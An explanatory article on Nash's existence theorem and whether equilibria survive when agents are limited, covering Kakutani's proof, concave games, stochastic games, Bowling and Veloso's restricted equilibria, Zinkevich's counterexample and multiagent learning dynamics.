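# Does a Nash equilibrium still exist when AI agents are limited in computation or abstraction?

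## Nash's existence theorem and the assumptions its proof uses

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium, provided the players may choose their actions at random. Economists use the idea to predict how competing firms and bidders behave, and computer scientists use it as a target for programs that learn by playing against each other.

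Learning algorithms depend on the existence of an equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso (2011), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, point out that some algorithms compute an equilibrium directly and are mostly ill-defined if there is none. Others only look for the best reply to what the other players are doing. If several best-reply learners all stop changing their strategies, each is playing a best reply to the rest, which is an equilibrium by definition. So in a game without an equilibrium, these learners can never all stop changing their strategies.

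Nash's proof assumes that each player can play every strategy in the game, mix strategies in any proportion and always find a best reply. But an AI agent has a fixed number of parameters, finite memory and limited computation, and it often plans in a simplified model of the game. Whether an equilibrium still exists under these limits depends on which step of the proof they affect.

### Games, strategies and best responses

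*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a finite game as a set of players, a finite set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of pure strategies. A strategy is a plan that specifies what the player does in every situation the player can distinguish from others. Machine learning papers usually call it a policy. When all players move once and at the same time, a pure strategy is just an action.

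Rock-paper-scissors is the standard small example. A player scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The table shows the row player's payoffs; the column player's payoffs have the opposite sign.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any other available strategy, given what the other players do. For example, paper is the best response to rock. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. None of the nine pairs of actions in the table is a Nash equilibrium, because either player could win by switching in the three ties, and the loser could win by switching in the other six.

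Rock, paper, scissors does have an equilibrium if the players can randomise. A player using a mixed strategy draws one pure strategy at random before play, according to a list of probabilities that sum to 1. Suppose the column player draws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. The row player's expected payoff, the average over outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is s − p from rock, r − s from paper and p − r from scissors. If r, p and s are all 1/3, each of these payoffs is zero, so the row player cannot gain by changing strategy. The same holds with the roles reversed, so it is an equilibrium for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3.

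This equilibrium is also the only one. Each player's three expected payoffs add up to zero, so the largest is at least zero. At an equilibrium each player earns its largest payoff, so neither earns less than zero. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, both earn exactly zero. The row player's largest payoff is therefore zero, and because its three payoffs add up to zero, all three must be zero, which forces r = p = s.

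At the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses each move with probability 1/3. Neither player gains by mixing this way, since always playing rock does just as well against an opponent who mixes evenly. The even proportions matter because the opponent could exploit any others.

### The theorem

Nash published two proofs of the result. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proves it in a short note using a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani, which David Gale had suggested using. The 1951 paper gives a different proof and states the result in its familiar form, "Every finite game has an equilibrium point".

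John von Neumann had already proved the theorem for two-player zero-sum games, in which the players' interests are exactly opposed. By his minimax theorem, the highest payoff one player can guarantee itself equals the lowest payoff to which the other can hold it. Nash noted that this is equivalent to the existence of an equilibrium in these games. He extended the result to any finite number of players with any payoffs.

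A game that is not zero-sum may have several equilibria with different payoffs. In the game that Bowling and Veloso call Bach or Stravinsky, two players receive nothing unless they choose the same concert. If both choose Bach, the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, these payoffs are reversed. Both outcomes are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses their preferred concert with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3, which is less than either player gets in the other two equilibria. Nash's theorem guarantees that at least one equilibrium exists but does not show how to choose among several.

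### What randomisation contributes

A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. The set {rock, paper, scissors} is not convex because it has no member halfway between rock and paper. If players can randomise, a coin toss between rock and paper is that halfway point. One player's mixed strategies then form a filled triangle with the three pure actions at its corners. The triangle is convex because any point on a line between two mixed strategies is also a mixed strategy. With more actions, the mixed strategies form a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle.

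Randomisation also makes a player's expected payoff linear in their own mixture. Irfan explains why in *Explanation of Nash's Theorem and Proof with Examples*. The expected payoff is the sum, over all combinations of actions, of each combination's payoff times its probability. Since the players draw independently, that probability is a product with exactly one factor from each player, so the calculation never multiplies two probabilities from the same player. If the others keep their strategies, the payoff from a mixture is therefore the average of the payoffs from its actions, weighted by their probabilities.

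Irfan's example is the game of Hawk and Dove. Two Doves get 3 each, two Hawks get nothing, and a Hawk that meets a Dove gets 5 and leaves it 1. If player 1 plays Dove with probability p and player 2 with probability q, player 1 expects

p + 5q − 3pq.

For a given q, this is a straight line in p with slope 1 − 3q. If q is below 1/3, the line rises and the best response is to play Dove for certain. If q is above 1/3, the line falls and the best response is to play Hawk for certain. If q is exactly 1/3, the line is flat and every p is a best response.

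Linearity implies that a mixture is a best response only if every pure strategy to which it gives positive probability is itself a best response. Otherwise the player could gain by shifting probability from a worse pure strategy to a better one. Conversely, any mixture of pure best responses is also a best response. Nash used this condition as a test for equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the set of best responses is therefore always a corner of the triangle, a whole edge, or the whole triangle, all of which are convex. For example, against an opponent who plays rock with probability 1/2, paper with 1/6 and scissors with 1/3, rock and paper each earn 1/6 on average while scissors loses 1/3, so the best responses are the mixtures of rock and paper, including each played alone.

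### The proof

Kakutani's theorem extends L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem that a continuous function from a simplex into itself maps at least one point to itself. *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem* (Kakutani, 1941) replaces the function with a map F that assigns a set F(x) to each point x of a set S in Euclidean space. The theorem requires S to be non-empty, convex and compact, where compact means that S is bounded and contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. Each F(x) must be a non-empty convex subset of S. F must also have a closed graph, which means that whenever points x₁, x₂, … converge to x, and points y₁, y₂, … chosen from F(x₁), F(x₂), … converge to y, then y belongs to F(x). Under these conditions, some point x lies in its own set F(x).

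To prove this for a simplex, Kakutani divided it into smaller and smaller simplices, chose one point of F(x) at each corner x, and interpolated linearly between the chosen points. The result is a continuous function, so Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point for each subdivision. As the pieces shrink, some subsequence of these fixed points converges to a limit x*, and the corners of the pieces containing them converge to x* too. Because the graph of F is closed, the limits of the chosen points all belong to F(x*). The point x* is a weighted average of those limits, so it also belongs to F(x*), because F(x*) is convex. Kakutani then extended the result from simplices to any bounded closed convex set.

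Nash applied Kakutani's theorem to profiles, which are lists of one mixed strategy for each player. The best-response map F takes a profile x to the set F(x) of all profiles in which every player uses a best response to the others' strategies in x. If x belongs to F(x), its strategies are best responses to each other, so x is a Nash equilibrium. To prove that such an x exists, we still need to check that Kakutani's conditions hold.

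1. The set of profiles is non-empty, compact and convex. It is a product of simplices, one per player, and each simplex has these properties. For rock-paper-scissors it is a product of two triangles, a four-dimensional set.
2. F(x) is never empty. A player's expected payoff is a continuous function of its own mixture, and a continuous function on a non-empty compact set reaches a maximum.
3. F(x) is convex. If two mixtures both earn the maximum, linearity gives every average of them the same payoff.
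4. F has a closed graph. Suppose yₙ is a best response to xₙ for every n, that xₙ converges to x, and that yₙ converges to y. Take any alternative z. Against xₙ, yₙ earns at least as much as z does. Payoffs vary continuously with all the strategies, so the inequality carries over to the limit, and y earns at least as much as z against x.

Kakutani's theorem then supplies a profile that lies in its own set of best responses.

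The 1951 proof avoids set-valued maps. For each player and each pure strategy, Nash computed how much the player would gain by switching to it, counting a loss as zero. He then added each gain to that strategy's probability and divided the results by 1 plus the player's total gains, which shifts the player's mixture towards the pure strategies that offer gains. Suppose the row player always plays rock and the column player always plays paper. The row player loses 1. It would gain 1 by switching to paper and 2 by switching to scissors, so its new probabilities are 1/4 for rock, 1/4 for paper and 2/4 for scissors. The column player has nothing to gain by switching, so its probabilities stay the same.

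This rule is a continuous function, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some profile unchanged, and Nash showed that such a profile must be an equilibrium. Among the pure strategies a player uses, at least one earns no more than the player's average, so its gain is zero. If any other strategy offered a gain, the division would reduce the probability of the zero-gain strategy, and the profile would change. This more elementary proof still relies on a convex strategy set, on continuous payoffs and, in the step about the average, on linearity. If an agent's limits violate one of these assumptions, this proof fails too.

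### What goes wrong without each assumption

Even a game with only one player may have no equilibrium if the set of strategies is unbounded or not closed. Consider a game in which the player receives whatever number it names. If it may name any number, it has no best choice, because it could always name a larger one. If it may name only numbers below 1, it still has no best choice, since 0.999 beats 0.99, 0.9999 beats both, and so on.

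Rock-paper-scissors without randomisation shows that an equilibrium can fail to exist when the strategy set is not convex. The three actions form a compact set, every action has exactly one best response, and the best-response graph is closed. Only convexity fails, because the set excludes mixtures of the actions.

A game with convex strategy sets can still lack an equilibrium if the sets of best responses have gaps. Suppose a pursuer chooses x and an evader chooses y, both between 0 and 1. The evader's payoff is the square of the distance between them, and the pursuer's is the negative of that. The pursuer's best response is to match the evader's position. The evader's best response is to go to the end farther from the pursuer, and if the pursuer is at 1/2, both ends are equally good. The average of the two ends is 1/2, which is then the evader's worst choice. No pair of positions is an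 equilibrium, because once the pursuer has caught up, the evader wants to leave. Both strategy sets are compact and convex and both payoffs are continuous, so the gap in the evader's best responses is the reason no equilibrium exists.

A jump in the payoffs can also leave a game without an equilibrium. Suppose the pursuer's payoff is unchanged, but the evader now receives y when x is at most 1/2 and −y when x is greater. The evader's only best response is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. If the evader is at 1, the pursuer moves to 1, so the evader moves to 0. The pursuer then follows to 0, and the evader returns to 1. Every set of best responses is a single point, hence convex, but the graph of the evader's best responses has a break at x = 1/2. With the continuous payoff (1/2 − x)y instead, the evader is indifferent among all positions when the pursuer is at 1/2, so it is an equilibrium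 for both to be at 1/2.

### Infinite action sets and concave games

Finite games with free randomisation satisfy all the conditions automatically. Many games are not finite, such as those in which a firm sets a price or a robot sets a speed. *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) extends the argument to infinite action sets, provided the sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous. The equilibrium is again in mixed strategies. For example, in the game of pursuit with squared distance, the evader chooses each end with probability 1/2 and the pursuer stands at 1/2. The expected squared distance is 1/4, and neither player can improve on it.

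Glicksberg also remarked that equilibria exist when a player may use only a closed convex subset of its mixed strategies. In such a restricted equilibrium, no player gains by switching to another strategy in its own subset. This is encouraging for limited agents, because the proof does not require players to be able to use every mixed strategy. But these mixed strategies are random draws among whole strategies, and an agent that randomises separately at each move may be unable to reproduce them in a game with several moves.

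Economists instead do without randomisation and put a condition on the payoffs. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that an equilibrium exists in every concave game. In a concave game, each player's strategy set is compact and convex, payoffs are continuous in everyone's strategies, and each player's payoff is concave in that player's own strategy, meaning that the average of two strategies gives at least the average of their payoffs. Nash's proof uses linearity to show that the set of best responses is convex, but concavity is enough. If two strategies both give the maximum payoff, any average of them gives at least that much, so it is also a best response. Linear functions are concave, so Nash's theorem is a special case. Rosen's theorem doesn't cover the evader with the squared distance, because its payoff is convex in its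 own strategy.

Rosen's own setting was even more general, because the strategies available to one player could depend on what the others chose, as when several firms share a limited resource. *The Generalized Nash Game Proposed by Rosen* reduces this setting to a classical game and so derives Rosen's result from a theorem by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu.

Rosen also showed that the equilibrium is unique if the game satisfies diagonal strict concavity, a condition on all the players' payoffs together. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) defines this condition using v(x), the list of the gradients of each player's payoff with respect to that player's own strategy at profile x. For any two different profiles x and x′, the inner product of v(x) − v(x′) with x − x′ must be negative. Strict concavity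 of each payoff in the player's own strategy does not guarantee uniqueness. For example, if two players each choose a number between 0 and 1 and both lose the square of the difference, each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own number, but every pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium.

Someone designing an AI agent may find it hard to check whether a game meets the concavity condition in Rosen's theorem. Leon and colleagues proved that deciding whether a game is concave is strongly NP-hard once some player's payoff is a polynomial of degree three or more in that player's own strategy, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for all such games unless P = NP. The class of games they studied includes games among players who forget. They also constructed a series of increasingly powerful polynomial-time tests and showed that almost every concave game eventually passes one, though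 one cannot know beforehand how far along the series to go.

### Which limitations threaten which assumption

Together these conditions guarantee an equilibrium, but none of them is necessary. For example, two of the three equilibria in Bach or Stravinsky remain when the players cannot randomise, even though their strategy sets are then no longer convex. A limitation that breaks one of the assumptions therefore removes the guarantee, but an equilibrium may still exist.

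- Convex strategy set: an agent that cannot randomise breaks this assumption. Bowling and Veloso's example is Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm that is limited to one definite action in each situation. An agent confined to the policies that a small neural network can represent may break it too, since the average of two such policies need not be among them.
- Compact strategy set: some networks give every action a positive probability, so they can come as close as they like to always playing rock without ever reaching it.
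- Existence of a best response: an agent that chooses among programs of unlimited length may have no best program, if a longer one always does slightly better.
- Payoff linear or concave in one's own strategy: an agent that cannot tell two situations apart must use the same probabilities in both, so one probability can enter the payoff twice. A charge for computation can also destroy linearity, if a mixture costs more to run than its ingredients do on average.
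- Closed graph of best responses: a cost that jumps as soon as an agent starts to randomise makes the payoff discontinuous. An agent that stops searching early, or plans in a simplified model, may not play its true best response at all, and its replies can change abruptly when the other players change only slightly.

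## Limited strategy sets and a game with no equilibrium

Rock-paper-scissors ends after one move, so it captures few of the limitations of real agents. A robot or a trading program acts many times in changing circumstances, and its main limitation is often that it treats different circumstances alike. Bowling and Veloso studied such agents in stochastic games, where play moves from one state to another.

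### Stochastic games

In each state of a stochastic game, all players choose an action at the same time. Their joint action determines each player's reward and the probability of moving to each next state. A stochastic game with only one state is an ordinary repeated game, and one with only one player is a Markov decision process, the usual model of a single agent that learns by trial and error.

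Play may go on forever, so a player needs some way to compare streams of rewards. The usual choice is to discount the future. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its size, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A player's payoff from the starting state is then the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the player's reward at step t. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds about 0.35 to the payoff. The alternative is to use the average reward per step, and many of Bowling and Veloso's results hold for both measures.

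A strategy in a stochastic game may depend on everything that has happened so far, so each player has infinitely many strategies. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) points out that, as a result, Nash's theorem does not apply directly. For this reason, most research on learning concentrates on stationary strategies, in which the action probabilities depend only on the current state. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that zero-sum games with discounting have an equilibrium. Fink and Takahashi later proved that, under mild assumptions, games with any number of players and any payoffs have an equilibrium in stationary strategies.

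These proofs depend on the fact that when all the other players use stationary strategies, the remaining player faces a Markov decision process, in which a single stationary strategy is optimal from every state. Remembering the past therefore gives that player no further advantage. According to *Convex Markov Games* (2024), Fink's proof combines the values of the states with Kakutani's theorem.

### Two ways to model a limitation

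Bowling and Veloso use "limitation" for anything that can keep an agent from learning or playing an optimal strategy. Some limitations are physical, as when a robot's motor fails or its wheels slip. Designers impose others because an agent that had to learn a separate response to every state would need too much memory or time. It is easy to show that an equilibrium exists when the limitations amount to a change in the game, but limitations that remove strategies are much harder to analyse.

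Suppose a robot's gripper breaks, so that the command to grip has no effect. The robot may play badly in the original game, but it can still play optimally in an altered game where gripping is the same as waiting. Bowling and Veloso call this altered game the implicit game. It must be a stochastic game, and in each state, each of its actions must correspond to an action or a random mixture of actions in the original. An agent that explores by sometimes acting at random also fits this model. So does reward shaping, in which a designer adds artificial rewards to guide learning, such as a reward to a soccer robot for moving the ball up the field.

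With discounting, the altered game has an equilibrium because every such stochastic game has one, and the players can carry out the corresponding strategies in the original game. In the broken gripper case, the limited robots therefore have an equilibrium, since none can gain by any change it is able to make. The conclusion is weaker for reward shaping, because the agents are in equilibrium for the artificial rewards, but one of them might still earn more of the real reward by changing its strategy. A soccer robot that earns points for moving the ball forward may never learn to pass back to an open teammate, even when that is the best way to score.

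Other limitations remove some of the agent's strategies without changing the game. Bowling and Veloso define a restricted strategy set as any non-empty, compact subset of a player's stationary strategies. The table lists the limitations they considered and the models that straightforwardly describe each one.

| Limitation | Effect on the agent | Altered game | Restricted strategy set |
|---|---|---|---|
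| Broken actuator | One of its actions does nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Hardwired behaviour | It stops near an obstacle whatever its strategy | Yes | Yes |
| Poor control | Its actions do not always come out as intended | Yes | Yes |
| Exploration | It sometimes acts at random | Yes | Yes |
| Reward shaping | It pursues artificial rewards | Yes | No |
| State aliasing | It cannot tell some states apart | No | Yes |
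| Abstraction | It treats groups of states alike or uses ready-made sequences of actions | No | Yes |
| Subproblem reuse | It applies a stored solution to a whole region of states | No | Yes |
| Parameterised strategy | A few adjustable numbers determine its behaviour in all states | No | Yes |

State aliasing shows why an altered game cannot describe the limitations in the last four rows. A player of a stochastic game can choose its action probabilities in one state without affecting its choices in another, but an agent that cannot tell two states apart must use the same probabilities in both. Abstraction, subproblem reuse and parameterised strategies create similar links between states. Designers use these methods to make large problems manageable, so agents in large games usually have at least one of these limitations.

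### Restricted equilibria

In a restricted equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response among the strategies in its own restricted set. The equilibrium holds even if a player would do better with a strategy outside its set, because the player cannot use that strategy.

Bowling and Veloso begin with simple cases, which show that a restriction may or may not eliminate every equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has no restricted equilibrium if the players cannot randomise. But if each player has only one strategy, playing those strategies is a restricted equilibrium because nobody can switch.

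A Nash equilibrium of the full game remains an equilibrium of the restricted game if every player can still use its equilibrium strategy. No player could gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, so none can gain by switching to one of the strategies that remain. A restriction can therefore leave a game without an equilibrium only if it rules out every Nash equilibrium of the full game.

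Limiting players' memory does not prevent an equilibrium from existing. Zhu and Lin proved that players who remember only the last K steps have an equilibrium for any K. Existence also follows from the argument above, because players with some memory can ignore it and play the stationary equilibrium that Fink and Takahashi showed to exist. These are equilibria in the full sense, since a player would gain nothing from a longer memory if all the others stayed within K steps. But the length of memory does affect which equilibria exist. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains in the short run by defecting. With stationary strategies, the only equilibrium is for both to defect every time. If players can remember one step, both can play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last action. They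 then cooperate throughout, and this is an equilibrium if they value future rewards enough.

### A player that must choose paper half the time

A game can have a restricted equilibrium even when the restriction excludes every Nash equilibrium. In Bowling and Veloso's example, the column player in rock-paper-scissors must play paper exactly half the time but may divide the other half freely between rock and scissors, while the row player is unrestricted. This excludes the game's only Nash equilibrium, in which the column player plays paper with probability 1/3.

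Let the column player use rock with probability r, paper with 1/2 and scissors with 1/2 − r. The row player's expected payoffs are

- −r from rock,
- 2r − 1/2 from paper,
- 1/2 − r from scissors.

Rock always earns 1/2 less than scissors, so the row player never plays it. The column player wants to minimize the larger of the other two payoffs. Increasing r raises the payoff from paper and lowers the payoff from scissors, so the best value is where they are equal, at r = 1/3. The column player then plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), and the row player earns 1/6 per round from either paper or scissors.

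For this to be an equilibrium, the row player's mixture must give the column player no reason to change r. If the row player uses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3, rock earns the column player 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Scissors also earns 1/3, because it beats paper a third of the time and ties otherwise. The column player therefore does equally well with any mixture of rock and scissors, and neither player can improve its payoff with the strategies it has.

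The column player would still do better without its limitation. Paper loses 2/3 on average against the row player's mixture, so having to play it half the time turns a gain of 1/3 into a loss of 1/6. This restricted equilibrium is therefore not a Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors.

A limitation can benefit the player that has it, but never in zero-sum games or in games where all players receive the same payoff. In Bach or Stravinsky, for example, if the row player can only choose Bach, the column player's best response is to choose Bach too, which gives the row player its preferred outcome.

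### Convex strategy sets without an equilibrium

The restricted set in the last example is convex, because the average of two strategies that use paper half the time also uses paper half the time. Deterministic rock-paper-scissors has neither convex strategy sets nor an equilibrium. In games with a single state, convex restricted sets guarantee an equilibrium, by Rosen's theorem. This guarantee does not extend to all stochastic games. Bowling and Veloso give one, found by Martin Zinkevich, in which both players have convex strategy sets but there is no restricted equilibrium.

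The game is zero-sum and has three states, called start, left and right. The row player chooses between U and D, and the column player between L and R. In the start state there are no rewards and only the column player's action matters. L usually leads to the left state and R to the right state, but with a small probability ε the game moves to the opposite state. In the left or right state the players choose again, the row player receives the reward shown below from the column player, and the game returns to the start state.

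| State | U and L | U and R | D and L | D and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without restrictions, the column player can avoid all losses by playing L in the left state and R in the right state. The game then has an equilibrium in which the row player earns nothing.

Now suppose each player must use the same action probabilities in every state, as it would have to if it could not tell the states apart and remembered nothing of earlier play. The row player's strategy is then a number p, its probability of playing U, and the column player's is a number q, its probability of playing L. Both p and q can take any value from 0 to 1, so both strategy sets are convex and compact.

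To find the column player's expected loss in one round, from the start and back again, consider the two ways the move from the start can turn out. If the game moves to the intended state, the column player can lose only by switching letters. It may choose L at the start and then R in the left state, which costs it 1 if the row player plays D. Or it may choose R at the start and then L in the right state, which costs it 1 if the row player plays U. The total expected loss is q(1 − q)(1 − p) + (1 − q)qp, which simplifies to q(1 − q). If the game moves to the opposite state, the column player can lose only by repeating itself. L followed by L costs it 1 if the row player plays U, and R followed by R costs it 1 if the row player plays D. Weighting these two cases by their probabilities gives a loss per round of

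(1 − ε)q(1 − q) + ε[pq² + (1 − p)(1 − q)²].

Discounting multiplies this by the same positive constant whatever the players do, so it does not affect their best responses.

The column player's probability q appears squared because the player uses it twice in each round, once to choose a state and once to act there. The coefficient of q² is −(1 − 2ε), which is negative when ε is below 1/2. The loss is then strictly concave in q, so it is lowest at q = 0 or q = 1. The column player loses εp if it always plays L and ε(1 − p) if it always plays R. Its only best response is therefore L if p is below 1/2 and R if p is above 1/2. If p is 1/2, L and R are equally good and every mixture of them is worse.

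The table shows the column player's expected loss per round when ε is 0.1.

| | Column always plays L | Column mixes evenly | Column always plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row always plays U | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Row mixes evenly | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Row always plays D | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The game therefore has no restricted equilibrium. In an equilibrium, the column player would have to always play L or always play R, since no other strategy is ever a best response. If the column player always plays L, the row player earns εp, so the row player's only best response is U, but then the column player does better with R. If the column player always plays R, the row player earns ε(1 − p), so the row player's only best response is D, but then the column player does better with L.

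Three of the four conditions in Kakutani's theorem still hold. The strategy sets are convex and compact, a best response always exists, and the payoffs are continuous, so the graph of best responses is closed. The fourth condition, that each set of best responses is convex, fails when the row player mixes evenly, because the column player's only best responses are then q = 0 and q = 1. Bowling and Veloso proved that a restricted equilibrium exists whenever the strategy sets and the best-response sets are all convex.

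Convex best-response sets are sufficient for an equilibrium to exist, but not necessary. *Convex Markov Games* covers games in which a player's payoff can depend on how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The conditions of Kakutani's theorem can fail in these games, but a more general theorem shows that they still have equilibria. That theorem allows a best-response set to be non-convex, as long as the set can be shrunk continuously to a single point within itself. A set of two separate points cannot be shrunk this way, so the theorem does not apply to Zinkevich's game.

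The example depends on the small chance ε of ending up in the wrong state. If ε is 0, the column player loses q(1 − q) whatever the row player does. The column player can then lose nothing by always playing L, and the row player cannot earn more, so this is an equilibrium. If ε is small but positive, a column player that always plays L sometimes arrives in the right state and plays L there too, which gives the row player a reason to choose U.

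The game also shows why limited agents need a weaker notion of optimality. In an unrestricted Markov decision process, one strategy is best from every state. Here, if the column player mixes its actions, the row player would prefer to play D in the left state and U in the right state, but it must use the same probabilities in both. Bowling and Veloso therefore call a strategy optimal if it maximises the payoff from the starting state alone.

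### When the agent tosses its coin

The column player's difficulty depends on when it randomises. The strategy set is convex under a form of averaging in which the average of "always L" and "always R" is a strategy that tosses a fair coin at every step. That strategy often plays L then R, or R then L, which are the worst sequences for the column player.

Suppose instead that the column player tosses one coin before the game and plays either L throughout or R throughout. Its expected loss is the average of εp and ε(1 − p), which is ε/2 for every p, so the row player can't improve on this. If the row player mixes evenly, the column player can't do better than ε/2 either, so the game has an equilibrium with this one extra option. In the terms of Nash's theorem, the single toss is a mixed strategy over complete plans, and the players' payoffs are linear in such mixtures.

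Bowling and Veloso excluded these initial draws deliberately. A stationary strategy needs one probability for each action in each state, so with 2 actions and 20 states it takes 40 numbers. A draw among all deterministic strategies would need a probability for each of 2²⁰ strategies, more than a million. They also argued that committing to one deterministic strategy for the whole game is artificial for a learning agent. These are good reasons not to represent every possible draw, but an agent in Zinkevich's game only needs to toss one coin and remember the result. Whether the counterexample applies to a particular program therefore depends on whether the program can store that bit and act on it in every state.

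Storing the result of a random draw lets an agent do more, even if it already has some memory. Zhu and Lin show that a random draw among strategies with K steps of memory may not be equivalent to any single strategy with K steps of memory, even one that randomises at every step. The best response to such a draw may also need more than K steps of memory, because earlier play can reveal which strategy the opponent drew.

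### What happens to learning agents

Bowling and Veloso also tested whether limited agents can learn a restricted equilibrium, using an algorithm called WoLF-PHC ("Win or Learn Fast" policy hill-climbing). Each player estimates how well its actions perform and gradually shifts probability towards the best one. It changes its strategy slowly when it is doing better than expected and quickly when it is doing worse. Bowling and Veloso (2002) had introduced this "Win or Learn Fast" principle in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* and proved that learners following it converge when they play each other in a restricted class of repeated games.

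In the experiments on limitations, two such learners first played rock-paper-scissors without restrictions, and both approached the even mixture. When one player had to use paper half the time, the learners approached the restricted equilibrium calculated above, although the free player was not told about its opponent's limitation. The free player earned about 0.167 per round.

The other game was Colonel Blotto, in which one player divides four regiments between two battlefields and the other divides three. The player with more regiments on a battlefield wins one point plus one for each regiment it defeats there. Without restrictions, the learners approached an equilibrium in which the player with four regiments had an expected payoff of 14/9 per round. When two of that player's regiments were placed at random, its expected payoff fell to 0. The learners also settled sooner, within a run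 of about 300,000 trials rather than 1.2 million, because the limited player had less to learn.

These old experiments were small and covered only single-state games with a convex restricted set, where an equilibrium must exist. They show that a simple learner can find a restricted equilibrium, but Bowling and Veloso did not run the algorithm on the game that has no restricted equilibrium.

Learners can fail to reach an equilibrium even when one exists. In fictitious play, each player chooses a best response to the other players' past actions. Shapley proved in 1964 that this does not lead to an equilibrium in every game, and *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes how such learners can end up in a stable cycle instead. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) studies two players who take turns switching to their best pure strategy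 in games with random payoffs. These players often cycle through a subset of their strategies indefinitely. But each of these games has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, so a better learning algorithm could in principle reach it.

No learning algorithm could converge to an equilibrium in Zinkevich's game with the restricted strategy sets, because the game has none. If the players start with U and L and take turns playing their best responses, the column player switches to R, the row player to D, the column player back to L and the row player back to U. The column player's loss alternates between 0 and ε as long as they continue. A common remedy for cycling in zero-sum games is to use each player's average strategy over time, which in rock-paper-scissors is the even mixture. Here the column player's average strategy is q = 1/2, which loses 1/4 per round. If ε is 0.1, that is two and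 a half times the most it could lose by always playing L.

A learner that makes only small changes may not cycle. Suppose the players are at U and L, and ε is again 0.1. The column player loses 0.1 per round and would lose nothing if it always played R. But if it reduces its probability of L from 1 to 0.9, its loss rises to 0.162, and it does better only when that probability falls below 1/8. A player that tests small adjustments will therefore keep playing L, and the row player has no reason to leave U. Both have stopped learning without being at an equilibrium, so the fact that such learners settle down does not prove that they have found one.

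Some algorithms, such as Littman's Minimax-Q, an early algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games, aim instead for the strategy with the best worst case. This goal still makes sense when there is no equilibrium. In Zinkevich's game with a small ε, the row player's safest strategy is to mix evenly, which guarantees it ε/2 per round. The column player's safest strategies are to always play L or always play R, either of which limits its loss to ε. But these strategies are not best responses to each other, because if the column player always plays L, the row player can double its payoff by switching to U.

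## Conditions that guarantee an equilibrium among limited agents

Zinkevich's game has no restricted equilibrium because the column player can have two best responses with no other best response between them. Lemma 1 of Bowling and Veloso guarantees an equilibrium when the restricted sets and the best-response sets are all convex, a condition that excludes such gaps. The other conditions of Kakutani's theorem always hold for restricted sets.

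The lemma is hard to apply directly, because it requires knowing a player's best responses to everything the others might do. Bowling and Veloso therefore looked for conditions that are easier to recognise. The table lists the five cases in which they proved that an equilibrium exists.

| Game | Condition on the restricted sets | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One state | Convex | Discounted or average |
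| Any stochastic game | Statewise convex | Discounted |
| No player affects the transitions | Convex | Discounted or average |
| One player controls the transitions | Statewise convex for that player, convex for the others | Discounted |
| All players receive the same rewards | Compact | Discounted or average |

The single-state case follows from Rosen's theorem, but Nash's theorem is enough if the restricted set has finitely many corners, since each corner can be treated as a new action. For the player that must choose paper half the time, the corners are (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). Rosen's theorem also covers sets with curved edges. For example, a designer might require an agent's strategy to have a minimum entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The average of two strategies has an entropy at least as high as the average of their entropies, so the permitted set is convex, but its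 edges may be curved, in which case finitely many corners can't describe it.

### Separate choices in each state

A restricted strategy set is statewise convex if averaging any two permitted strategies, with weights that may differ between states, always gives another permitted strategy. Equivalently, the player has a convex set of action probabilities in each state and can choose from each set independently.

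The sets in Zinkevich's game are convex but not statewise convex. "Always L" and "always R" are both permitted, but combining them to play L in the left state and R in the right state is forbidden.

If the sets are statewise convex and rewards are discounted, an equilibrium exists. The proof has three steps.

1. Fix the other players' strategies. Suppose one permitted strategy is best from the left state and another is best from the right state. The player can combine them by using, in each state, whichever has the higher value there. Some permitted strategy is therefore best from every state at once.
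2. Any two strategies that are best from every state have the same value V(s) in each state s. These values satisfy the Bellman equations, which set V(s) equal to the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.
3. If the player averages the two strategies, the same values V(s) still satisfy the equations. With discounting the equations have only one solution, so the average is also best from every state. The set of best responses is therefore convex, and Lemma 1 applies.

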